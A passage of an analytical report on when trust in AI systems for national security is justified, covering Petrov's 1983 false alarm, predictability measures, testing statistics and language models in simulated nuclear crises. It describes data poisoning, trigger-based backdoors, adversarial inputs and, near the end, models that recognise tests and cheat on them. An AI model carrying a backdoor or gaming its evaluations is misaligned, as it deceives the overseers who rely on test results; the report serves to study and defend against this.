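|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished interface | Justified | Unwarranted | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Rare failure | Unjustified on this occasion | Warranted | Justified if the tested error rate suits the stakes | Justified |
| Hidden backdoor | Justified until the attacker uses it | Warranted for ordinary traffic, unwarranted for hostile traffic | Unjustified | Depends on how one describes the method |
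| Classified test results | Depends on later performance | Warranted if bad results would have stopped the order | Unjustified for the officer | Justified if the approval process is reliable |

In the interface case, only the good outcome supports the analyst's trust. The case is slightly awkward for Durán and Formanek because the analyst's beliefs about particular images do come from a reliable system. But their stricter rule also requires a good reason to think the system is reliable, which the analyst lacks. In the rare failure, only the bad outcome counts against the team. An organisation that judged by outcomes would therefore punish the team, which had done its work properly, and reward the analyst, who trusted the system because they liked its display.

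The standards differ most in the backdoor case. In the alteration test, if experimenters made the system worse at spotting ordinary intrusions, the team's trust would fall, and the experimenters would conclude that the trust was warranted. If they instead removed the backdoor, the team's trust would not change, even though the system had become much safer. The result therefore depends on the contract, meaning what the team trusts the system to do. Their trust is warranted for catching ordinary intrusions but not for catching intrusions by an attacker who has tampered with the system.

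The team's trust is unjustified under Taddeo and colleagues' standard, and it would be even if the system had no backdoor, because the record would look the same. This is harsh on an honest supplier, but it is the right result for a decision made beforehand, because the team cannot tell whether its system has a backdoor.

The method standard does not settle the backdoor case. Inferring from a clean record that a system is sound works well where nobody tampers with systems, but badly where a capable enemy does. Goldman considered judging a method only by how it performs in a "non-manipulated environment", to deal with an imaginary demon who makes wishful thinking come true. Others have proposed judging a method by how it performs in normal conditions. The first proposal would be a mistake in national security, where enemies manipulate whatever they can reach, and the second works only if normal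 conditions include such manipulation.

The standard based on evidence and stakes is the most useful before a decision, because it concerns what the organisation can know at the time. The alteration test is better suited to checking whether staff notice when a system gets worse. The method standard matters when people must depend on evidence they cannot see, as the officer does.

### How feelings and social pressure mislead

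Trust based on an interface is one example of people judging a system by something easier to assess than its performance. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps captain, describes this problem in military units. It starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A soldier who cannot tell how well a system performs may instead respond to how friendly it seems, or to a sense that it is a loyal member of the team.

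Thompson sorts the influences on trust using the rational, affective and normative accounts that Ryan compared. Rational influences are information about the system's job, how well it does that job and what it is doing now. Affective influences include a human-like voice and a manner that suggests the system is listening and anticipating the user's needs. Normative influences include the unit's attitudes and the feeling that a teammate ought to do its part. Only the rational influences depend on how good the system is.

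Thompson accepts that emotional and social influences can strengthen trust that already has a rational basis, but they become harmful when they substitute for information the user doesn't have. They can also reduce trust. A machine that looks almost human makes some people uneasy, and they may reject a good system for that reason alone.

The thesis is about how to exploit this weakness in an enemy. If US forces had compromised an enemy's AI system, they could try to keep its users confident, for example by drawing attention to the system's good results in legitimate tests. Those results would be true, so one side can mislead the other even through rational influences. Thompson warns that the plan could backfire if the enemy then used the faulty system to choose targets and killed civilians.

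Thompson suggests making an enemy doubt a sound system by placing a decoy aircraft on a runway for the enemy's satellites to photograph, hiding it, and then publicising the real aircraft's presence in another country. After several repetitions, the enemy might conclude that its image-recognition system was faulty. Thompson calls the resulting distrust unjustified, but that is debatable, since a system that cannot tell a decoy from an aircraft is failing at part of its task.

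Thompson did not test any of this experimentally, and few of the studies the thesis relies on used military personnel. The thesis plausibly explains how people come to trust a system for bad reasons, but it does not show how often soldiers do so or how strong the effect is.

### Justified distrust

Jacovi and colleagues define distrust as believing that a system cannot keep its contract and refusing to depend on it for that reason. Someone can therefore lack trust in a system without distrusting it. Distrust is warranted if the system's real shortcomings caused it.

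The best-known example in national security predates modern AI. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

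Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the alarm as false. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The warning system was new, and he did not think it was ready. Ground radar had shown nothing, although it could not have detected missiles until they came over the horizon. He also cited a gut feeling, and said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

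The base-rate formula from earlier helps separate the good reasons from the luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system reported 99 percent of real attacks and raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, the alarm had about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. If international tension had raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the alarm would have had about a 50 percent chance of being genuine, which is close to Petrov's estimate.

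Suppose a real attack had a 5 percent chance of beginning with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Observing the small number would then divide the odds of a real attack by ten. A starting probability of 1 percent would fall to about 0.1 percent, and one of 50 percent would fall to about 9 percent. Petrov's main reason was a good one at either starting point, but nobody had the real figures.

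The stakes also supported Petrov's decision. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, so waiting for radar would have done much less harm than starting a nuclear war by mistake. This argument justifies his refusal to act on the alarm more clearly than his report that it was false, because an officer who only lacked trust in the system could have reported the alarm as unconfirmed.

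His reasons also differed in how they related to the machine. He doubted the system because it was new and unready, which was a real weakness, so that distrust was warranted. His argument about the five missiles was about American strategy, and it would have led him to dismiss a real launch of five missiles even if a perfect system had reported it. He also had a gut feeling, and Goldman lists hunches among the unreliable processes. An experienced officer's sense that something is wrong may be better than most people's guesses, but one correct call cannot show whether his was.

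Petrov was therefore justified in his distrust, for reasons he could state, but he was also lucky to be right. If five missiles had really been on their way, he would have had almost the same reasons for distrust when he picked up the telephone, and he would have been wrong.

### When the organisation is justified and its member is not

The officer with the classified test results resembles Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day he finds himself believing, for no reason he can identify, that the president is in New York. His method is reliable, so on a simple reading of Goldman his belief is justified, yet most people feel that it isn't.

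The officer is better placed than Norman, because an order to use the system is some evidence that it works. The strength of that evidence depends on how the organisation approves systems. Suppose 90 percent of the systems that reach an approval office are sound, and the office passes 95 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. Nearly 99 percent of approved systems are then sound. If the office passes everything, the figure stays at 90 percent and the order adds no evidence that the system works. The officer sees the same order in both cases, so cannot tell how much confidence the order deserves without some idea of how strict the office is.

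In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) consider people who depend on the joint output of a human and an AI system without helping to produce it, such as patients and regulators. They hold that such a person is justified in accepting a prediction if, and only if, a reliable interaction between the human and the system produced it. Signs of reliability include training staff in how the system fails, recording when staff override it, reporting incidents and telling users about updates. In a security organisation, different offices hold the records of these practices, and one person may never see them all.

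An organisation can have good grounds for trusting an AI system that none of its members has alone. Testers know the error rates, engineers know where the training data came from, and operators know what has gone wrong in the field. Alvin Goldman proposed that a group's belief is justified to the extent that its members' beliefs are justified and the group has a reliable way of combining them. Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, dispute the details, but the proposal fits this case. It implies that expertise within the organisation is not enough to justify its trust if the testers' warnings never reach the people who approve the system.

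The officer may have little say in whether to use the system. Thompson notes that some organisations require staff to use a system whether or not they trust it. If the officer cannot check or stop the system, the arrangement counts as trust in the control-based sense, whatever the officer believes. The people who set up that arrangement, rather than the officer, need good grounds for it. The officer can be justified in obeying them without being justified in believing that the system works.

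This division of labour has limits. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, argues that if a speaker's belief is unjustified, a listener who accepts it on the speaker's word also holds it without justification, however careful the listener is. If the testers did poor work, then, the officer's confidence is unjustified even though the officer is not at fault.

New evidence can also make a justified belief unjustified. Someone who sees a vase that looks red is justified in believing that it is red until a friend says that it is a white vase under red light. Similarly, an officer who sees the targeting aid mark an ambulance as a military truck may no longer be justified in using it for that task, even though headquarters, which hasn't heard about the error, still is. If headquarters has no way to receive such reports, its method of approving systems is less reliable than its test results suggest.

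## Why unpredictable behaviour undermines trust

Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system needs to know how it will behave in cases that have not yet arisen. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, calls the difficulty of knowing this the predictability problem. It defines predictability as how far people can tell what a system will do.

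Unpredictable behaviour is a problem whether the results are good or bad. A trained model's parameters and input determine its output, but that does not help an organisation that could not have foreseen the output when it deployed the system. Taddeo and colleagues argue that designing, building and deploying a system involves so many steps that nobody can account for every source of error. They add that even a system without errors may produce "formally correct (but unwanted) outcomes" that nobody foresaw.

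A military hospital's network-defence system that is judged only by the number of intrusions it stops might stop one by disconnecting the operating theatres. Searching the system for errors beforehand would not reveal this danger, because by its designers' measure the system made no errors. Someone would have to think of the case in advance. The report's proposals, which include keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), allow for some remaining unpredictability.

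### Predictability and similar properties

A system can be predictable without being good, as with an image classifier that finds every vehicle on clear days and misses every vehicle in snow.

| Property | What it concerns | The classifier that fails in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Whether people can say in advance what it will do | High for anyone who knows about the snow |
| Reliability | Whether it is consistently right under stated conditions | Perfect on clear days, nil in snow |
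| Robustness | Whether it copes with faulty, unfamiliar or manipulated inputs | Poor |
| Explainability | Whether people can find out why it did something | Unknown, since the pattern does not reveal the cause |

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022) defines robustness as reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks. A classifier that fails in certain weather does not meet that standard, but an officer with a weather forecast can still use it safely by anticipating when it will fail. Explanations usually come too late to give such warning. After an accident, engineers may work out that a model mistook a shadow for a vehicle, even though none of them could have predicted the error.

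Some researchers use these words differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat predictability as one part of reliability and measure it by whether a system's stated confidence matches its success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) does the same. Both works also measure consistency, which is whether a system gives the same result when it repeats a task. Consistency does not guarantee predictability in the broader sense, because a program may give the same answer to a new image every time without anyone knowing that answer beforehand.

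### Measuring unpredictability

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, give the idea a mathematical form. They do not try to forecast everything a system does. They forecast its validity, meaning whether the result will be acceptable by some chosen measure, such as being correct or safe. In simplified notation, unpredictability is

$$U_b=\min_{f\in F_b}\operatorname{mean}\big[S(v,f(i,s,u))\big]$$

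Here $i$ is a particular task, $s$ the system, $u$ the user and $v$ the validity of the actual result. A forecaster $f$ estimates the chance of a valid result, and $F_b$ is the set of forecasters available within a budget $b$. $S$ is a penalty for forecasting badly, and the mean is over $\mathcal{E}$, the mix of tasks, systems and users that will occur. Unpredictability is therefore the average penalty that the best forecaster within that budget would receive.

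One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 images out of 100. One fails on the 10 images that show snow, so a forecaster who can see the weather is always right and scores 0. The other fails at random. The best forecast for it is 90 percent every time, which gives an average score of

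$$0.9\,(0.9-1)^2+0.1\,(0.9-0)^2=0.09$$

If the officer does not use the first classifier when it snows, it makes no errors on the remaining 90 images. The officer has no similar way to avoid the second classifier's errors. A forecaster who could not see the weather would score 0.09 on both classifiers, so unpredictability depends on the forecaster as well as the system.

Predictability alone is not enough, since a system that is always wrong is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues make this point with software that sends complaints to one of five departments. They give a predictability of 0.20 to a version that chooses at random, but by their own definition it should be 0.80, because someone who always predicted an error would be right four times in five.

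To use a system, an organisation needs to know where it is both good enough and predictable enough. The earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a validity envelope as the largest part of $\mathcal{E}$ in which expected validity is at least $\omega$ and the forecasting penalty is at most $\sigma$. If the officer requires perfect accuracy, the first classifier's envelope is every image without snow. The second classifier has no envelope because it is 90 percent accurate in all conditions.

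### Where unpredictable behaviour comes from

Conditions unlike the training data are the most familiar source. Armed forces rarely publish their systems' failures, so Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot, looked at self-driving cars instead. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorts their 2023 crashes in California into four kinds:

| Kind of crash | Share | Anticipated in design |
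|---|---|---|
| The car apparently braked for an obstacle that did not exist | 50% | No |
| Someone else did something unexpected | 33% | No |
| The car missed a real obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| The car saw correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

If these figures are right, 83 percent of the crashes were of kinds the designers had not anticipated. However, Cummings infers the largest share from crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a self-driving car that braked suddenly. About 30 percent of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, and some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason.

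A 2023 accident in San Francisco shows how a system that copes well with ordinary traffic can fail in an unfamiliar situation. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car made by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but still hit her. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings argues that such failures came to light only because the cars drove on real streets. An army can test a system on a range, but it cannot gain years of wartime experience with it before a war begins.

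Enemies can also deliberately make a system behave unpredictably by slipping false examples into its training data, which is known as data poisoning. In their 2019 article on cyber defence, Taddeo and colleagues cite a study in which adding 8 percent erroneous data to a drug-dosing system changed the dosage by about 75 percent for half of the patients.

Backdoors are harder to notice because the model otherwise behaves normally. In another study, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a model's training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model misread any stop sign with the sticker. A military equivalent would be a classifier that recognises every tank except those with a certain mark on the turret.

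An attacker may not need access to the training data. Researchers made a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle, and changes to individual pixels that people cannot see can have similar effects. Taddeo and colleagues point out that nobody could test every possible alteration. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, an article in *International Security*, lists secrecy rules, gaps in collection, corrupted data and spoofing as obstacles to having adequate data for strategic warning.

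Language models are another source of unpredictability because they can answer the same question differently each time. A model produces text piece by piece, usually by drawing at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely continuation, but its answers can still vary. Servers process requests in changing batches, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the model's choice when two continuations are almost equally likely.

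Rabanser and colleagues tested how much this matters for AI agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at task $t$, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A model scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected many models' results, although most models handled simulated technical faults well. Over the two years, accuracy improved much more than reliability. The models' confidence also came closer to their success rates, but on the general-assistant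 tasks it did not distinguish successes from failures noticeably better than before.

People and other systems also affect what an AI system does, which is why Taddeo and colleagues recommended in 2022 that governance should focus on teams of people and machines rather than on the AI alone. Suppose two countries' automated defences each treat sudden blocking of traffic as a sign of attack and respond by blocking traffic themselves. Even if both work as designed, a harmless fault on one side could cut the two networks off from each other, and testing either system alone would not reveal this risk.

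### Language models in simulated crises

Early experiments on military advice used language models that developers have since replaced. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave each model a description of a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked it to recommend a course of action to the US president in its own words. They ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers in each.

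To compare the answers, they used software that scores how far two texts differ in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They first checked the scale on texts they had altered in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

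All five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, a president would have received one of two proposals by chance. One was to withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs and send no more personnel for the time being. The other was to spend $200 million to speed up automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannons if Chinese maritime militia threatened them.

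Lowering the temperature reduced the variation, but even at 0.2 the differences between answers were larger than rewording alone would explain. The researchers also set the temperature to zero for the four OpenAI models and phrased the same question in 20 ways. For three of the models, changing the phrasing caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2. An officer could therefore have changed the advice without realising it, just by wording the question differently.

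Variation can also help expose hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Shrivastava and colleagues cite two studies which found that inconsistent answers can indicate hallucinations, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it is less confident. An analyst could therefore ask a question several times and distrust details that change. But this check would miss a hallucination that the model repeats every time, and agreement between answers is not evidence that they are true.

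In the largest test of newer models, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by international-relations experts. They expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

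In each of the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the scenarios. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers agree | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
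|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An official who asks a model a question only once can't see how much its answers vary. If the model recommends a nuclear option with probability $r$ in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-r)^n$. When $r$ is 10 percent, the recommendation has a 10 percent chance of appearing in a single run and a 41 percent chance of appearing at least once in five runs.

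Consistent models were not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent in escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. A model's behaviour in one kind of scenario was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

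Across the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Added pressure is harder to justify as a reason for different advice, but it raised the share significantly for three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

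The experiment had no human comparison, so it does not show that generals would be more consistent. The scenarios had no correct answers, and five experts might also disagree about them. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options and used a temperature of 1, which encourages variation. The models had to choose from a list, and when a small follow-up test let them reject all the options on escalation prompts, they did so 19 percent of the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a single answer cannot represent a model's advice than that the advice is worse than a person's.

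In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own and then secretly chose its actual move. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored full nuclear war at 1,000 points, and the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450.

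GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, its median peak escalation was 175 points, the level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline it was 900, above the level for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, so someone who had tested it only in those would have wrongly expected restraint under a deadline.

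Its opponents made much the same mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. The game's rules included random accidents, and one turned the campaign into full nuclear war.

Payne's evidence is more limited than that of Jensen and colleagues. Each model played only twelve games against the others. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Models playing a national leader may also behave differently from models advising one. The finding still matters for testing, because real crises have deadlines and a test without one could miss the behaviour.

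### The argument against trust

These results support an argument that Taddeo and colleagues made about cybersecurity in 2019. In a form that covers national security more widely, it runs as follows:

1. Trust in a system is justified only if someone can assess the chance that it will behave as required, and that chance is high enough for the stakes.
2. When a trained system operates where an enemy can interfere with it, nobody can assess that chance.
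3. Trust in such a system is therefore unjustified.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it still allows reliance on the system under supervision. The first premise also allows for a system that sometimes fails, as long as someone can say how often. A paper from the US National Intelligence University (2023) raises a similar concern, identifying people's claims to understand AI fully, rather than technical failure, as the biggest security risk from AI.

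Zhou and colleagues' formula helps show why the second premise is plausible when there is an enemy. An assessment holds only for a particular mix of cases, $\mathcal{E}$, and an enemy can change the mix. The classifier that fails in snow is right 90 percent of the time if one image in ten shows snow. If the enemy moves vehicles only when it snows, the same unchanged classifier misses all of them.

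A weakness with a pattern is easier for the owner to manage than random failure, but also easier for an enemy to exploit. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time and fails at random, an enemy can't lower its accuracy by choosing the weather. When failures do follow a pattern, the owner needs to know it at least as well as the enemy does, but with a backdoor, only the enemy knows it.

### People are unpredictable too

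Armed forces trust officers whose decisions they cannot foresee, so unpredictability alone cannot rule out trust. This objection defeats any version of the first premise that requires certainty. It is weaker against a version that requires only that the chances can be assessed, because people are fairly good at judging one another. The essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, republished by *Scientific American*, argues that shared human experience lets people predict each other but not AI.

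Some evidence suggests that people are poor at predicting when an AI will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe two online experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who also ran a field test with a parenting chatbot. Participants judged the AI as they would a person. They distrusted it after it failed a question they found easy and trusted it too much after it answered a hard one correctly. Their forecasts of its success had an average Brier score of about 0.25, which is what someone would score by answering "50 percent" every time. A well-calibrated forecaster would have scored 0.15.

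The participants were members of the public, and an analyst with years of experience of one system might do better. The crisis experiments also do not show that people are more predictable under pressure. But the experience that lets a commander judge a deputy does not automatically apply to a machine, so the organisation needs another way to assess the machine.

### A chess program's victory is predictable

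A strong chess program raises a different objection, to the second premise. An amateur opponent cannot predict its moves but can be almost sure that it will win. An article from Mind Matters (2019) argues that nobody could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than any person, since that would require being as intelligent as the system. It also quotes a description of intelligence as combining "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

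Zhou and colleagues accept this distinction, which is why they forecast validity. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, need to know whether they will arrive safely, not when the car will brake. Being unable to foresee what a system will do next therefore does not by itself make the system impossible to assess.

But chess has features that many security tasks lack. Its rules define victory completely, and a program may sacrifice its queen to win because lost pieces do not count in the result. A defence system could likewise meet its objective by sacrificing a hospital's network to stop an intruder, which is the kind of formally correct but unwanted result that the 2022 report describes. When the means matter as much as the outcome, the forecast has to cover both. Chess opponents also cannot change the rules or tamper with the program during a game, but an enemy state may try to do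 the equivalent.

A better challenge to the second premise is software that learns to predict when another AI system will fail. Zhou and colleagues describe one forecaster, which rated tasks on 18 scales of the abilities they require and predicted how 15 language models would perform. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. In an older study with GPT-3 models, researchers rejected the tasks that a forecaster gave less than a 1 percent chance of success. This avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers.

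These results show that people can often assess a trained system, but none of them covers tasks that an enemy designed to fool it. A forecaster that learned from a model's past performance would have no evidence of a backdoor until someone used it. Rabanser and colleagues also left deliberate attacks out of their tests. The second premise is therefore too broad if it covers every trained system in national security, but it is hard to dispute where an enemy can choose the inputs or may have had access to the training data.

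An enemy has more control over a model's inputs in some tasks than in others. A model that summarises an agency's own archived reports on an isolated network mostly receives inputs that the agency has chosen. Its operators can measure how often it fabricates, provided they have reason to think nobody has tampered with the model. A classifier that searches for an enemy's missile launchers receives pictures of whatever the enemy decides to show. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust the classifier than the summariser, even if both make the same number of mistakes in tests.

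## What testing, track records and explanations can prove

Evidence about an AI system can come from how it reaches its answers or from how often those answers are right. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "intrinsic" when it is based on the system's reasoning and "extrinsic" when it is based on the system's behaviour. Some patients trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, and others because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses.

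Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons, and to find that this matches what the user already regards as good reasoning. A small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but an official who knows nothing about missile sites cannot tell whether the questions are the right ones. An expert can, and the official may then trust the system on the expert's word, which Jacovi and colleagues count as an extrinsic ground for trust.

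Extrinsic trust is really trust in the way someone evaluated the system. Besides expert opinion, the evidence can be results from actual use or from a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind any valid test:

- The data are accurate and representative of the cases that matter.
- Conditions will not change much after the test.
- The measure matches the contract, so that a system can do well only if it can do what people expect of it.

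A test of a missile-launcher detector would violate the first assumption if the people labelling the photographs mistook decoys for launchers. It would violate the second if the enemy bought a new kind of launcher the following year, and the third if the testers reported average accuracy to a commander who needed to know how many launchers the detector missed.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose all three assumptions hold and the system passes every trial. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers commonly claim that the rate is below $p$ once this chance is 5 percent or less, which requires

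$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

The last row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which considers software that has to be extremely reliable. Small demonstrations prove much less than they seem to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that, by the same formula, 20 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 13.9 percent. An interceptor that hit all 20 of its practice targets might still miss one in eight in the future.

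"95 percent confidence" describes the test, not the system. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would still get through 299 trials without a failure about one time in 20. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials if the system never fails during testing, and 473 if it fails once.

Misses and false alarms need separate trials. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks, a team would have to test it on 300 hostile network connections. If one connection in 10,000 is hostile, the team would have to examine about 3 million real connections to find that many. It could stage the attacks instead, but then the result would depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

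Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that tests without failures are strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in a public benchmark. This lowers the odds that its failure rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent by a factor of about 14, but lowers the odds that the rate is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and most catastrophic failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

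Mathematical proof can replace some testing. If engineers can prove that a program is correct in all but a millionth of cases, they only have to test the remaining cases. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would then take about 3,000 trials instead of 3 billion. Proof could work for ordinary software around a model, such as a rule that stops a weapon from firing outside a set area. It is much harder for the model itself, because nobody has a formal definition of, for example, what a tank looks like.

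### Updates, unrepresentative trials and adversaries

Trials are evidence about the version tested. When a supplier replaces a model, the count of trials starts again at zero, unless there is good reason to think that the change does not affect the task. Smaller changes can matter too. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a robot's controller acts, or how much of its past observations it uses, alters the system under test. For a language model, equivalent changes include new instructions, tools and document collections. At 100 trials a day, a 30,000-trial test takes 300 days, so an organisation could never finish one on a model that its supplier updates every three months. It could keep using the old version, but it would then go without the supplier's fixes.

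The formula also requires independent trials, and trials that share equipment, operators or conditions may not be independent. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 300 photographs taken on ten flights. If photographs from the same flight always succeed or fail together, they count as only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. A test also provides little evidence about conditions it rarely includes. If only three of the 300 photographs show snow, the test rules out only failure rates in snow above 63 percent.

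Published results often omit the information needed to make these corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. One result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, so the attempts could not be counted as independent trials. A reported failure rate of 0 percent may not mean that there were no failures if the developer does not state the number of trials or how it rounded the figure.

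One technique, conformal prediction, gives the user a set of possible labels instead of a single guess. Testers take labelled images that were not used to train the model and score how well each true label fits the model's prediction. They then choose a threshold that 95 percent of the true labels meet. For a new image, the software lists every label that meets the threshold, so a blurred vehicle might be labelled "truck or ambulance". A long list shows the analyst that the prediction is uncertain.

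Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained the technique's limits at a US Army workshop, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). The 95 percent is an average over all cases. If 4 percent of vehicles were ambulances, the lists could omit "ambulance" every time it was the right answer and still meet the target. The standard method also assumes that new data resemble the old. Roth presented a version that meets the target within chosen groups and still works when the data change unexpectedly. However, its guarantee applies over the long run, so it may give little protection in the first hours after an enemy changes tactics.

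Test results predict performance even less well against an enemy, because random trials measure only how often failures occur by chance. Suppose one in a million ways of painting a truck makes a detector miss it. A test with 30,000 random paint schemes would probably find no failures, and the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But an enemy with a copy of the detector could try millions of schemes on a computer, find one that works and paint every truck that way, so that the detector would miss them all.

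Organisations therefore also use red teams, which search for ways to make a system fail. Kaur shows that the value of a failed attack depends on how much more often that attack succeeds against a flawed system than against a sound one. If an attack would defeat 90 percent of flawed systems and 10 percent of sound ones, its failure divides the odds of a flaw by nine. In the earlier case, which compared a failure rate of 0.1 percent with half that rate, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a system failure to provide the same evidence. But if the attack would defeat 85 percent of sound systems instead of 10 percent, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

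These percentages are illustrative, and an organisation will rarely know the real ones. It could estimate them by planting backdoors in some copies of a model and counting how many its red team finds, but this would measure the team's skill only against the kinds of backdoor the organisation had thought of. A red team can prove that a system can fail in a particular way by making it do so repeatedly, but finding no failures doesn't prove that the system can't fail.

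### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, reports that it has become more common for general-purpose models to tell when they are being tested and to find loopholes in tests. Both threaten the third assumption, because a model can then do well on a test without being able or inclined to do well in real use.

AI models can exploit loopholes in tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks by all five leading models it examined. A score that counts completed tasks would overstate what such models can do without cheating, so testers have to look at how a model reached its result.

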